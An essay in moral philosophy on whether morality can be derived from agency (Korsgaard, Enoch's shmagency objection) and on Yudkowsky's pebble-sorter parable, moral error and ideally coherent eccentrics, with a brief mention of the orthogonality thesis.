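This explains why people often feel that they couldn't live with themselves if they failed in an obligation, which Gewirth's argument leaves out. A sailor on watch, for example, has a reason to stay awake that a passenger doesn't have, and he may feel this way about falling asleep. But people have felt the same way about bad roles. A planter may value himself as a master and think it weak to let a slave answer back. Korsgaard can reply that his identity as a master depends on his identity as a human being, and that he can't value his own humanity while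 despising it in the people he owns, but this reply works only if steps 5 and 6 do.

According to Step 5, I have to value whatever in me makes things matter to me, but it isn't obvious why. A man who loves his dinner couldn't enjoy it without an appetite, yet he may wish that he had a smaller one. Korsgaard's later essay *Valuing Our Humanity* puts the point differently, arguing that when we take the things that are good for us to be good absolutely, and so worthy of rational pursuit, we express the value that we necessarily place on ourselves. The captain might answer that he has never taken his ship to be good absolutely, only good for him, and that he doesn't expect anyone else to care about it.

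Critics have worried most about step 6. Korsgaard's summary goes quickly from "you must value your own humanity" to the conclusion that human beings are valuable and "Enlightenment morality is true". The fourth lecture of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) treats the step at more length. There Korsgaard asks how people can obligate one another, and argues that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. On this view, when the runaway begs the captain not to open the hatch, the captain can't help hearing someone giving him a reason, rather than mere noise.

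Understanding a reason is different from having it, even if the captain can't help understanding the runaway's reason. He knows exactly why the runaway wants to stay hidden, and that is how he knows to lock the hold before sending for the marshal. So Korsgaard's argument has trouble at the same step as Gewirth's, the step from what matters to me to what I owe you.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch argued in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) that even if one of these derivations were repaired, and showed that nobody could act without accepting morality, it would not be enough.

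His argument relies on a comparison with chess. To play chess, a person must try to checkmate her opponent, and this aim makes some moves better than others. But it doesn't follow that she has any reason to make the better moves. If the building is about to collapse, advancing the rook may still be the correct move, as Silverstein (2015) notes in *The Shmagency Question*, but the player should get out. The aim of chess matters to her only if she has some reason to be playing, and the rules of chess can't give her that reason.

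Enoch thinks that agency is similar. He imagines someone who hears Korsgaard's argument and grants that nobody can count as an agent without aiming at whatever she says agents aim at, but who then asks, "But why should I be an agent?" This person would be happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. According to Enoch, constitutivists can establish only conditional claims such as "if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to keep your promises". They would still have to show that we have a reason to be agents, and that reason would have to come from something other than the nature of agency.

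Ferrero thinks the comparison with chess fails because agency differs from every game in two ways. Everything we do on purpose is an exercise of agency, including playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to learn it. Agency is also "closed" under reflection. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent and then ask whether agency is worthwhile, because only agents can weigh reasons. Even someone who wonders whether to kill himself is looking for a good enough reason, and so is still exercising agency. A creature that was truly indifferent to reasons might make the same sounds as Enoch's objector, but Ferrero compares it to a parrot that has learned to recite the objection.

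Enoch suggested that a person who can't quit the game of agency could at least play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero replies that people who go through the motions of chess are intentionally doing something else, such as humouring a nephew, whereas someone who intentionally goes through the motions of agency is still exercising agency.

Ferrero concedes that this disarms the objector without refuting him. Enoch went further in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), arguing that even if people can't avoid doing something, it doesn't follow that they should do it. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, illustrates the worry with a made-up game of stealing food from children. The game has rules that determine what counts as playing well. Even if I couldn't stop playing, I would have no reason to steal the food.

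Silverstein defends constitutivism but agrees that appealing to the inescapability of agency is the wrong way to do it. He points out that people escape agency every night by falling asleep. We do have to act in order to escape it on purpose, but he also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and that doesn't make his office inescapable. He thinks the question of whether to be an agent depends on who is asking. An agent can sensibly ask it and use the norms of agency to answer it. Those norms may even give her reason to stop being an agent, for instance by throwing herself on a grenade to save her comrades. Something that can't act for reasons has no reason to do anything, so the question doesn't arise for it. We could say that rocks perform "ractions", but we wouldn't discover any reasons for raction by doing so. For Silverstein, to be a reason for action just is to stand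 in the right relation to whatever makes someone an agent, and this needs no further reason to support it.

Paakkunainen, who also sides with the constitutivists, accepts that the shmagent's question makes sense but thinks constitutivists don't need to answer it. A tomato is red because of the way its surface reflects light and the way people see. We don't need another red thing to explain its colour. Similarly, if the nature of agency explains why some considerations are reasons, we don't need a further reason to be agents.

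This is a fair answer to the demand for a prior reason. But, as Paakkunainen accepts, constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give us reasons when the standards of the food-stealing game don't.

### Martians and minimal agents

Evan Tiffany, a later critic, argues that constitutivists switch between two senses of "agency". He accepts that nobody can argue their way out of agency in a minimal sense, such as being able to act for reasons. But Korsgaard's argument needs a much richer kind of agency, which includes a commitment to Kant's moral law. Tiffany objects that constitutivists use the minimal kind to show that we can't escape agency, then use the rich kind to show that morality follows from it.

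Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks this is too quick. On Korsgaard's theory, anyone who acts at all has the rich kind of agency, so there is no minimal kind to fall back on, and Tiffany can't just assume that she is wrong. In his own objection, Leffler grants her theory and considers creatures that it leaves out. He imagines Martians who are intelligent and well informed, and who do whatever their beliefs and desires lead them to do. They deliberate, weigh some considerations more heavily than others and can explain their choices, but universal laws play no part in their psychology. On Korsgaard's theory they are not agents, so they should have no reasons. Yet they seem to have reasons just as we do, and they could sensibly ask whether to become agents.

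A constitutivist could reply that Martians have reasons of a different kind, as animals might. Leffler finds this disingenuous, because we can imagine the Martians to be as much like us as we please. Silverstein's paper suggests another reply. Whether beings moved only by belief and desire can act for reasons is a question about what action is, and Enoch had promised to grant the constitutivists' answer to that question. This is a good reply to Enoch, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to persuade the captain. Hume thought that human beings are moved in much the same way as Leffler's Martians. If he was right, the captain is moved in that way too, and Korsgaard's theory doesn't apply to him.

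### Too little authority or too little content

A derivation can fail because it lacks authority, meaning that someone can reject its conclusion without making a mistake. It can also have authority but yield too little content to count as morality. Silverstein distinguishes Enoch's objection, which is about authority, from that of the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who has argued that the aims of agency are too minimal to determine much about what we should do.

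The main problem with the least ambitious versions is that they supply too little moral content. James Dreier holds that agents as such are disposed to take what they believe to be the means to their ends. It is hard to see how anyone could act without ever doing this, but a slave-catcher who buys a faster horse to catch more people fully meets this standard. J. David Velleman holds that every action aims partly at making sense to the person who performs it. This rules out more, but a planter who has always thought of himself as a master makes perfect sense to himself when he behaves like one. Sharon Street thinks that coherent agency has no fixed moral content at all.

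Kant, Gewirth and Korsgaard all reach conclusions with plenty of moral content, so their problem is authority. The captain could hardly deny Gewirth's conclusion at step 4, but it does not cover the runaway. Step 5 brings in the runaway, and it is the step the captain can reject. Korsgaard's argument changes in the same way between steps 5 and 6, although her step 5 is already open to doubt.

Tying agency closely to morality creates another difficulty. If nobody could act without obeying the moral law, a planter who sold a child would not be acting, and we couldn't blame him for it. Korsgaard's later work avoids this by saying that agents follow the law to some degree and can do so badly, as a chess player can make a legal but terrible move. On this view the planter is a defective agent, but he may ask why he should care about that if his plantation is profitable.

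Michael Smith holds that the function of an agent is to realise its desires, and that an agent who does this as well as possible would also have certain desires that favour moral behaviour. Leffler counts Smith among those who say that we ought to be agents of a certain kind, rather than that we can't help being such agents. Smith's view therefore doesn't depend on agency being inescapable, but it requires some prior standard that makes one kind of agent better than another. Leffler argues that such views leave it undetermined which reasons we have.

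Someone might try to derive more moral content by starting from human agency in particular. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, raises a problem for views that derive standards of good and defective agency from what human agency is like. Common negative assumptions about disability may distort our picture of human capacities, so that we overlook the possibility that some disabled ways of acting are compatible with excellence. A description of human nature can include the prejudices of the people who wrote it, as slaveholders' theories about who was fit to govern himself did.

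Even a successful derivation would leave some moral questions to settle. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) sets aside whether constitutivism is true and considers a version that requires us not to interfere with other people's rational capacities and to help people have them. It argues that not interfering matters more. On that view, the captain would have a strong reason not to hand the runaway over and a weaker reason to risk his ship by carrying him to a free port.

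## The pebble-sorters and how a person can be wrong about their own morality

The selfish captain seemed out of reach because no argument could begin with something he accepted and end with what he owed the runaway. But he might be wrong about his own values, so that they don't support the verdicts he gives. He could make this mistake even if there were no moral facts independent of human minds and no premise that every agent accepts. Yudkowsky, who had argued that no argument could convince every possible mind, wrote a parable about a species that makes such mistakes, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008).

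### Heaps of 91 and 1957

The members of this species eat, mate and trade only so that they can go on building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct. Early sorters built small heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles and weren't sure about larger ones. Then a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his admirers built many more. Over the next few centuries, as the admirers lost power, the best-educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. They eventually scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original, made of 91 different gemstones.

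Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 19 pebbles next to a heap of 103. The country that had held out reluctantly conceded that everyone should stop building heaps of 1957, at least for the time being.

The heaps that the sorters come to agree on all contain a prime number of pebbles, a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, though Yudkowsky never states this rule. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103. So the philosopher's exhibit amounted to a proof, although the sorters could not have explained why. Anyone can check it by counting out 19 rows of 103 pebbles, but finding those factors takes more work. A sorter who tried dividing 1957 by each prime in turn would fail seven times before reaching 19. Showing that a heap of 1951 is correct would take fourteen failed divisions, one for each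 prime up to 43. The sorter could stop there because a number above 1 that isn't prime always has a prime factor no bigger than its square root.

Some philosophers in the story, the Heap Relativists, deny that pebble-sorting has made any progress. They say opinion about heaps has wandered at random, and that every age thinks it has improved because it condemns whatever differs from its own practice. They cite the quarrels over large heaps as proof that nothing ever made 91 incorrect. If someone points to 13 as an obviously correct heap, the relativists reply that finding this persuasive is just another convention.

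Readers who know about primes can see that the relativists are wrong. About a quarter of the whole numbers up to 100 are prime, so if the heaps were only a matter of fashion, most of the approved ones would not be prime. But the sorters now correctly approve of 7, 13, 19, 23, 29, 101 and 103, and correctly reject 8, 9 and 91. Their quarrel over 1957 shows only that large numbers are hard to factor. The sorters can't check their own record this way because they don't know that primality is the standard. They can see only that later generations agree more, and, as with human agreement about slavery, the agreement alone doesn't tell them why it grew.

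### What the sorters can learn by reasoning

The sorters' feelings track primeness without their knowing it, much as someone can hear that a piano is out of tune without knowing about frequencies. This is why they can make mistakes, argue about them and improve. If one of them discovered what a prime number is, they could settle every dispute about a heap's size by calculation, given enough time. They would not need any new values. A sorter who had always wanted correct heaps but had built heaps of 91 would learn that those heaps were incorrect.

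The same calculation gives no one a reason to sort pebbles unless they already want to. A human reader can accept every step of the proof about 1957 without wanting to scatter anything. Such a reader hasn't made an arithmetical mistake and doesn't disagree with the sorters about which numbers are prime. Whether humans would be right to call the sorters' way of life pointless is a separate question. The sorters' arithmetic, like the sums of Hume's merchant, motivates only people who already want something it helps them get.

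At the end of the parable, the sorters are about to build a self-improving artificial intelligence, and the Heap Relativists warn that it might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most sorters find this absurd, because more intelligent creatures have always built better heaps. Fish build none, and the sorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, build heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9. The sorters think that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have seen its error once it became intelligent enough and switched to 101 or 103. So they press ahead, throwing algorithms together at random. But their evidence about intelligence comes from creatures that already care about heaps. A mind without that passion could know exactly which heaps the sorters would call correct and have no interest in building them, so Biko's machine could know that 91 is 7 × 13 and still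 make heaps of 91.

### How Bob can be wrong about abortion

Yudkowsky thinks humans are in much the same position as the sorters. In an essay he published soon after the parable, he describes a person's morality as a compact specification that produces verdicts, most of which the person has never seen. He compares it to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, so its table has twelve rules. Started on a blank tape, it writes so many 1s that their count has 1,440 digits, and then stops. Someone could memorise all twelve rules without having any idea what the machine would do.

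People know even less about their own morality, because they haven't seen the rules either. A commenter on a repost of the parable, *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, says that some computation fixes which actions are right for humans, but humans don't know the algorithm, just as the sorters don't know how to test for primes. Instead, people have reactions to particular cases and general principles they have built on those reactions.

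Yudkowsky gives the example of Bob, who thinks that abortion is wrong. Bob may think so because he mistakenly believes that fetuses are aware of the world outside the womb. If he learned that they aren't, he might change his mind about abortion without changing any of his terminal values. A slaveholder might change his mind about slavery in the same way if he discovered that the people he held were not content.

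Bob may also have drawn the wrong general principle from his own values. He needed some view of what consciousness is to decide who counts as a person, and that view may have been confused. If he understood consciousness better, he might stop talking about when life begins and say something different about which beings matter for their own sake. An argument could lead him there if he found it, but valid moral arguments can be hard to find, like the factors of 1957. This mistake is more interesting than one about fetuses because correcting it changes how Bob states his own terminal values. Hume allowed for mistakes about facts and means, and Yudkowsky adds false beliefs about what one ultimately wants.

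Something Bob would disown might also be influencing him. He grew up Christian and now thinks his upbringing shouldn't count when he weighs a moral question. But it still tips the balance against abortion without his noticing, so his verdict doesn't come from the considerations he accepts.

It isn't always clear which influence distorted Bob's morality, though. At university, he may have rejected his upbringing to impress his friends, and he might disown that motive as well if he knew about it. We then have to decide whether his error is opposing abortion or rejecting the upbringing that led him to oppose it. Yudkowsky mentions that he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to take Bob's word on this.

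Finally, Bob may be wrong about what morality is. He may think that God's word determines what is right, and that the Bible prohibits abortion. If he would stop believing that God's word determines what is right once he learned what the universe is really like, then every rule he has adopted because of that belief is suspect. A believer will reply that God really does exist and lays down the moral law. Yudkowsky's theory can't refute this, and implies only that Bob's rules depend on whether it is true.

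None of these mistakes makes it likely that Bob is wrong about abortion in particular. His friend Sally, who thinks abortion is permissible, could make all of them in the opposite direction. She may underestimate what a fetus can feel, or have picked up her opinion from a father whose influence she would reject. But the example does show that a person can sincerely report his deepest convictions and still be wrong by his own standard, whether or not moral realism is true.

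### Chappell's objection

Yudkowsky was replying to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who thought that Yudkowsky's theory made moral disagreement impossible. For example, Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means that his own morality prohibits abortion, and Sally means that hers doesn't, they can both be right, just as one person can be hungry while another isn't. But Bob and Sally obviously disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky had analysed something other than morality.

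Chappell assumed that nobody could dispute what Bob's morality prohibits. Yudkowsky answers that people can, because Bob himself may be wrong about it. Yudkowsky sees that this can't be the whole reply, because Sally is usually talking about abortion rather than offering Bob a theory of his own psychology.

So he adds that Bob and Sally believe they share a standard. Sally expects that most people would come to agree with her if they knew the facts and had heard the arguments that she has, and Bob expects the same for his view. At least one of them is therefore mistaken. If their standards turned out to differ fundamentally, both would be mistaken in thinking that they disagreed.

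A machine that wants only paperclips and one that wants only pencils wouldn't disagree in this sense. They might fight over a shipment of metal, but each could accept everything the other believes, including which course of action would yield the most pencils. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of humans and pebble-sorters. He calls what the sorters pursue "p-right" and keeps "right" for what humans are trying to get at when they argue about morality. When a sorter splits an incorrect heap of 38 into two correct heaps of 19, both species can agree that this is p-right and that it isn't something anyone morally ought to do. Yudkowsky therefore denies that he is a relativist, since in his view "right" doesn't mean "whatever the speaker approves of", just as "prime" doesn't mean "whatever the sorters approve of".

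Chappell acknowledged that this is better than crude relativism. He pointed out that if he acquired a serial killer's desires, the theory would still count murder as wrong, because "wrong" in our language would still apply to murder. The killer would just be using the word for something else. Chappell also accepted that people's ignorance of their own values leaves a lot of room for mistakes, but he thought this only postponed the problem.

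Yudkowsky thinks Bob and Sally would have nothing left to disagree about if they had corrected all their errors and knew every fact, every argument and everything their standards imply. They would either have the same standards and agree about abortion, or have different standards and be talking about different things. Chappell thinks they could still understand each other perfectly, both ask what there is really reason to do, and give opposite answers, of which at most one is correct. He also thinks that someone who knew her fully corrected values favoured an action could still sensibly wonder whether it was right.

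This is possible only if something outside both their minds makes one of them right. Chappell accepts that there are brute facts about what is reasonable, which nobody can explain in other terms. He advises anyone who doesn't believe in such facts to become an error theorist.

Chappell's view seems closer to the way people use moral words. An abolitionist who told a planter that slavery was wrong meant to contradict him. On Yudkowsky's theory, whether he succeeded depended on workings of the planter's mind that neither man could inspect. But people may talk as though they share a subject when they don't, just as the accusers at Salem talked as though witchcraft were real.

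### How much people share

On Yudkowsky's view, most moral arguments are about a common subject only if most people have nearly the same standard. He thinks they do, including some psychopaths, who lack normal concern for others. He says a psychopath still shares our standard if full information would lead him to take a pill that gave him that concern. Yudkowsky would take the pill himself if he learned that brain damage had weakened his ability to care about people. He admits that some psychopaths might refuse it whatever they learned, but he thinks it is extreme to say that we have nothing to argue about with another human being.

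The pill is an imperfect test. A prisoner might take it only to get parole, which would show nothing about his standard. If he takes it because he wishes he cared about other people, he already has a desire that favours them, and the argument for the pill relies on it. A person also doesn't have to be a psychopath to refuse. The captain may love his wife and look after his crew. If someone offers him a pill that would make the runaway matter to him as much as his ship, he can reply that he would then give up the ship and be glad about it, which is what he wants to avoid.

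In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect people to be alike. A complex organ, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together. If gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A, natural selection won't favour B much until A is common. Suppose an organ needs six genes and each is present in a tenth of the population. The chance that an animal has all six is one in a million, so selection would rarely have a complete organ to act on. Yudkowsky concludes that complex machinery has to spread to the whole species as it evolves, one gene at a time. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He thinks the same is true of the machinery of the human brain, except where selection has pulled men and women in opposite directions.

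Commenters on the essay pointed out that he had overlooked some ways variety can persist. A gene may be useful when it is rare and harmful when it is common, so it neither dies out nor takes over. One commenter also disputed the claim that B can spread only once A is nearly universal, arguing that B can spread when only a fifth of the population has A, as long as B does no harm to those without A.

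Even if Yudkowsky is right about the machinery, people with the same machinery can use it differently, just as nearly everyone is born able to learn a language but they don't all learn the same one. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some feel much more than others, and for different people. The Turing machine in his own comparison could stop after a single step or run for ever if just one of its twelve rules were changed. If a person's morality unfolds anything like this, two people with almost identical specifications could end up with very different verdicts. Yudkowsky imagines Bob saying that he and Sally can treat their question as the same one if their meanings match "up to the third decimal place", but this is reassuring only if small differences in the specification stay small when it unfolds.

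Evidence from anthropology seems to give him only limited support, because the moral rules that societies share are too general to settle many disputes. The World Economic Forum (2019) reports on a study by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, whose group went through more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies and identified seven universal moral rules: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources and respecting other people's property. A slave trader could accept all seven and cite the last to demand that the captain hand back the runaway, while an abolitionist would say that a man can't be anyone's property.

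There is also evidence that people differ in how they judge those who break such rules. Davies (2022), in *Diversity of Norm Psychologies*, describes experiments in which people from different cultures differed over punishment and over how much someone's intentions matter to his guilt. If a traveller takes another man's bag, mistaking it for his own, two people who share the rule against theft may still disagree about whether he deserves blame.

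But neither kind of evidence answers the question directly, because both concern what people think now. Sorters who built heaps of 91 and sorters who scattered them had the same underlying standard, even though a survey taken during their quarrel would have shown bitter disagreement. Two peoples might also agree on everything they have been asked so far and still have different standards. To find out, we would need to know what people would think after correcting their mistakes, which nobody has observed.

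Recent writers on the forum LessWrong have tried to guess. They use Yudkowsky's term "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, for what someone would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from 2026, is optimistic about Putin, though its author thinks he has done terrible things. *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* takes the opposing view, and a commenter there guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy even when they are under no pressure. Even if that is right, Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell could still hold, since he never claimed that everyone shares the standard. It would be a more serious problem for his reply if ordinary people's corrected moralities failed to converge.

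### Primes are sharper than morals

The parable may make moral error look easier to understand than it is, because its criterion, primality, is perfectly sharp. Every whole number above 1 is either prime or not, however large it is and whoever is counting. A human mathematician with no interest in pebbles could correct the sorters' mistakes. We have no agreed test of this kind for moral verdicts, and none may exist.

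One reason is that people's reactions to easy cases may fit several different criteria. Suppose a second tribe of sorters has feelings that follow a slightly different rule, on which a heap is correct if its number can't be divided by any number from 2 to 40 other than itself. The two rules agree about every heap below 1681, because any smaller number that isn't prime has a factor in that range. Both tribes would have scattered Biko's heaps, and both would have given up on 1957. But 1681 is 41 × 41, so the first tribe would reject a heap of that size and the second would approve of it. Until somebody built one, the two tribes could have lived side by side for thousands of years, thinking they meant the same thing by "correct".

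Abortion may be a case like 1681. Bob might think that people matter because they are living human beings, or because they are capable of awareness. The two ideas give the same answer about his neighbours, his children and a runaway in the hold of a ship, but different answers about an early embryo. If Bob's morality contains one of these ideas and Sally's contains the other, they are like the two tribes, and learning more facts won't make them agree.

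Bob's morality may also contain neither idea in a definite form. Perhaps he would oppose abortion if he heard the arguments in one order and accept it if he heard them in another, with no mistake in either case. His specification would then have no single output for him to be wrong about. The Turing machine doesn't have this problem because its rules fix every step, and arithmetic does the same for the sorters. Evolution and upbringing may not have given Bob a morality that is fixed in this way.

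Moral error would still be possible, because a vague standard can have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but anyone who calls a man with a full head of hair bald is wrong. A planter who defends slavery because he believes the people he enslaves are content may be just as plainly wrong by his own standard, even if that standard doesn't settle questions about embryos.

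## Whether a coherent but pointless aim is a mistake

Most readers of the parable think that sorting pebbles is pointless, and the sorters would think the same about much of what we do. A sorter who visited a hospital would see people working all night without building a single correct heap. If we told her that the patients would otherwise have died, she might still judge the work by how many correct heaps the patients would build after they recovered.

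People who care about health and friendship, and not about pebbles, would react this way to the pebble-sorters whether or not any aim is pointless independently of what anyone cares about. So if you were 60% sure before hearing the parable that some aims are pointless in that sense, you should still be 60% sure afterwards. We can't tell from this reaction alone whether the sorters are making a mistake. We first need to know what kind of mistake we are accusing them of.

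### Grass, Tuesdays and stones

A heap of 91 is a mistake by the sorters' own standard. The harder case is a sorter who has corrected all such errors and still wants only heaps. She would be an ideally coherent eccentric, an imagined agent with bizarre aims but no false beliefs or inconsistency, and philosophers have invented several others.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls first wonders whether the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he really enjoys nothing else and nothing can change him, Rawls concludes that counting grass is central to what is good for him.

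Parfit's example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday. He knows it will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this man was irrational.

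The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. His aim is worse than pointless, but we can ask of him, as of the man who counts grass, whether he is making a mistake. He might be dangerous without being mistaken.

In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor, another American philosopher, discussed Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it always rolled back down. Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and put something in his veins that made him want to roll stones. He would then spend eternity doing what he most wanted to do, even though the stone still rolled back down. Taylor also imagined that the stones stayed at the top and became a beautiful temple. He thought this would be no improvement, because Sisyphus would finish the temple and then be bored for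 ever. He concluded that the meaning of a life comes from the will of the person living it, not from what the life produces, and if he was right, a contented sorter isn't missing anything.

### Internal and external reasons

The British philosopher Bernard Williams drew a distinction that helps clarify the dispute. A person has an internal reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead him from his existing motivations to being motivated to do it. Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits among these motivations, as well as desires. Sound deliberation also corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no internal reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin.

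An external reason would be a reason someone had even if no deliberation from his existing motivations could make him care about it. Williams took his example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing in his motivations could lead him to enlist, the family must mean an external reason.

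Williams thought there were no external reasons. He argued that a reason for someone to act must be able to explain his acting, and that the family tradition could explain Owen's enlisting only if Owen came to be moved by it. If Owen could reach that point by reasoning soundly from what he already cared about, the reason was already internal. If he couldn't, Williams didn't see what the family was claiming, except that they wanted him to enlist. Williams could still criticise people who had no reason to change. He could call a man who mistreats his wife cruel and selfish, even if nothing in the man would respond to her suffering.

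Most real people who spent every day counting blades of grass would have an internal reason to stop, because they would be lonely or would one day regret it. Rawls's man has no such motives. If he is nevertheless making a mistake, it must be because he has an external reason to do something else.

Parfit's man is a less clear case, because he does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a dispute among subjectivists, who think all our reasons come from our desires. Most of them, including Williams, count only the desires we have now, so they can't fault the man for choosing Tuesday unless one of his present desires counts against it. David Sobel holds instead that if we will later have a reason to get something, we already have a reason to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will have an excellent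 reason to avoid agony, so on Monday he has a reason to choose the milder operation.

Sobel defends this principle by saying it serves our concerns. Shemmer objects that this is circular, since the question was whether future concerns should count now. The principle also has odd results. If I foresee that I will lose my intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, I would have to start working towards a fortune I don't want. Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes count now. But even Sobel's principle gives no objection to a sorter, because she will never wish she had built fewer heaps.

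### A verdict by human standards

On Yudkowsky's view, "pointless" refers to a human standard, as "right" does, so it is true that sorting pebbles is pointless. The visiting sorter means that the work in the hospital is "p-pointless", which is also true. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* writes, "You can't unwind past your own intuitions," arguing that we can judge any intuitions only by using our own.

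This explains why we react so strongly and why the sorters react in the same way. The human standard includes enjoyment, so we can admit that a happy sorter's life has some point even if her heaps have none.

By the same standard, Caligula ought to stop torturing people. But if he understands this and carries on, Yudkowsky can't call that bad reasoning. So Yudkowsky and Williams would describe Caligula differently, but they would agree that no argument has to move him to stop.

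One might object that the sorters' word has the same role as ours, because when a sorter concludes that she "ought" to scatter a heap, that settles what she will do. If this role were enough to determine what the word refers to, humans and sorters would be talking about the same thing, and at least one species would be wrong. The philosopher Matti Eklund argued that the most ambitious realists are committed to a theory of this kind. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that adopting such a theory does nothing to secure their realism.

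The objection does point to something Yudkowsky's account may seem to leave unsettled. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, points out that, unlike scientific conclusions, conclusions about what is good or what we should do ideally lead to action. If I learn that helping at the hospital is right and that building a heap is p-right, I still have to decide where to go this afternoon. Yudkowsky can say that I will go to the hospital, because I am human and care about what is right. A realist wants to add that I would be making a mistake if I went to build the heap.

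### A failure to respond to reasons

Parfit thought that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever they care about. On this view, the man who chooses the Tuesday operation fails to respond to a reason he is fully aware of. Parfit also thought the man's pattern of concern was arbitrary, since pain is no less bad for falling on a Tuesday. He compared it with caring about people who live within a mile but hardly at all about anyone further away.

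Arbitrariness plausibly explains what is wrong in both of these cases, but the sorters' standard isn't arbitrary. It makes no exception for Tuesdays, and being prime is a simple property that the sorters didn't invent. The commenter who wrote that we can't unwind past our intuitions also thought that human intuitions were vastly more complex than the sorters'. If we judged the two species only by how simple and uniform their standards were, we would choose the sorters. Realists therefore have to say that the sorters care about the wrong thing.

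In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) holds that some psychologies are "fitting", meaning that they match the objective facts about what there is reason to believe, want and do. A fitting mind makes valid inferences, expects the future to resemble the past and treats the badness of pain as a starting point. Another mind could be just as coherent and think that pain is good. Chappell thinks this mind's views are wrong in substance even though nothing is wrong with their structure, and he accepts that no neutral test could show the error.

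Susan Wolf applied a similar idea to Taylor's Sisyphus in her lectures *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She held that for a life to be meaningful, people must love what they are doing and it must be worth loving. She saw two ways the gods' injection could work, neither of which seems enviable. It might delude Sisyphus into believing that rolling stones is valuable, or it might dull his mind until he no longer notices how tedious the work is.

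A sorter who thinks heaps are objectively important would be deluded in Wolf's sense, if Wolf is right about value. But a sorter could say, "I don't claim that heaps matter to the universe. I just want to build them." Wolf can reply that something good is missing from the sorter's life. That reply doesn't show that the sorter believes anything false, and Wolf admitted she had no satisfactory theory of what makes a thing worth loving.

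Realists needn't condemn every odd hobby. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought one would have to be "dotty" to suppose that the value of our most personal pursuits lies in their objects and not in us. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* defends that view, arguing that a robust realism leaves room for individual devotions. A realist of this kind could allow that the man in the park responds to something of real value in a lawn, and that his mistake, if he makes one, is that he doesn't respond to anything else.

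The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People sometimes assume instead that an intelligent enough being would notice if its aims were mistaken. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's Tuesday case to question Bostrom's thesis, as part of an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence. If indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, perhaps a brilliant mind would stop being indifferent. But realism doesn't guarantee this. Chappell is a realist, and he allows that someone with deeply mistaken values might know every truth of logic and never make an error in reasoning. He could consistently say that the sorters are wrong and expect the cleverest of them to go on sorting.

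### Filling in the eccentric's life

Street defends Humean constructivism. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* gives her definition of constructivism about practical reasons as the view that whether something is a reason for an agent depends on that agent's normative point of view. Her version is Humean because, unlike Korsgaard, she doesn't build any fixed moral content into points of view. On her view, people make mistakes when their judgements conflict with the rest of what they value. An ideally coherent eccentric has no such conflicts, so his bizarre aim isn't a mistake. Street thinks such eccentrics look mistaken partly because philosophers describe them so briefly.

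In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she tried to make this easier to accept by asking what Parfit's man would be like. Suppose first that his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he wakes up horrified and tries to get out of it. He then resembles two people with opposed interests who share a body. If we think he is acting wrongly on Monday, that may be because he is being cruel to his Tuesday self, as one person might be to another.

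Suppose instead that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either. Street calls this version Indy and gives him a strange evolutionary history. He goes through regular cycles in which he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. We would hardly call the monk irrational for choosing the coals, and once we know that Indy has a similar detachment, his choice of operation looks sensible too.

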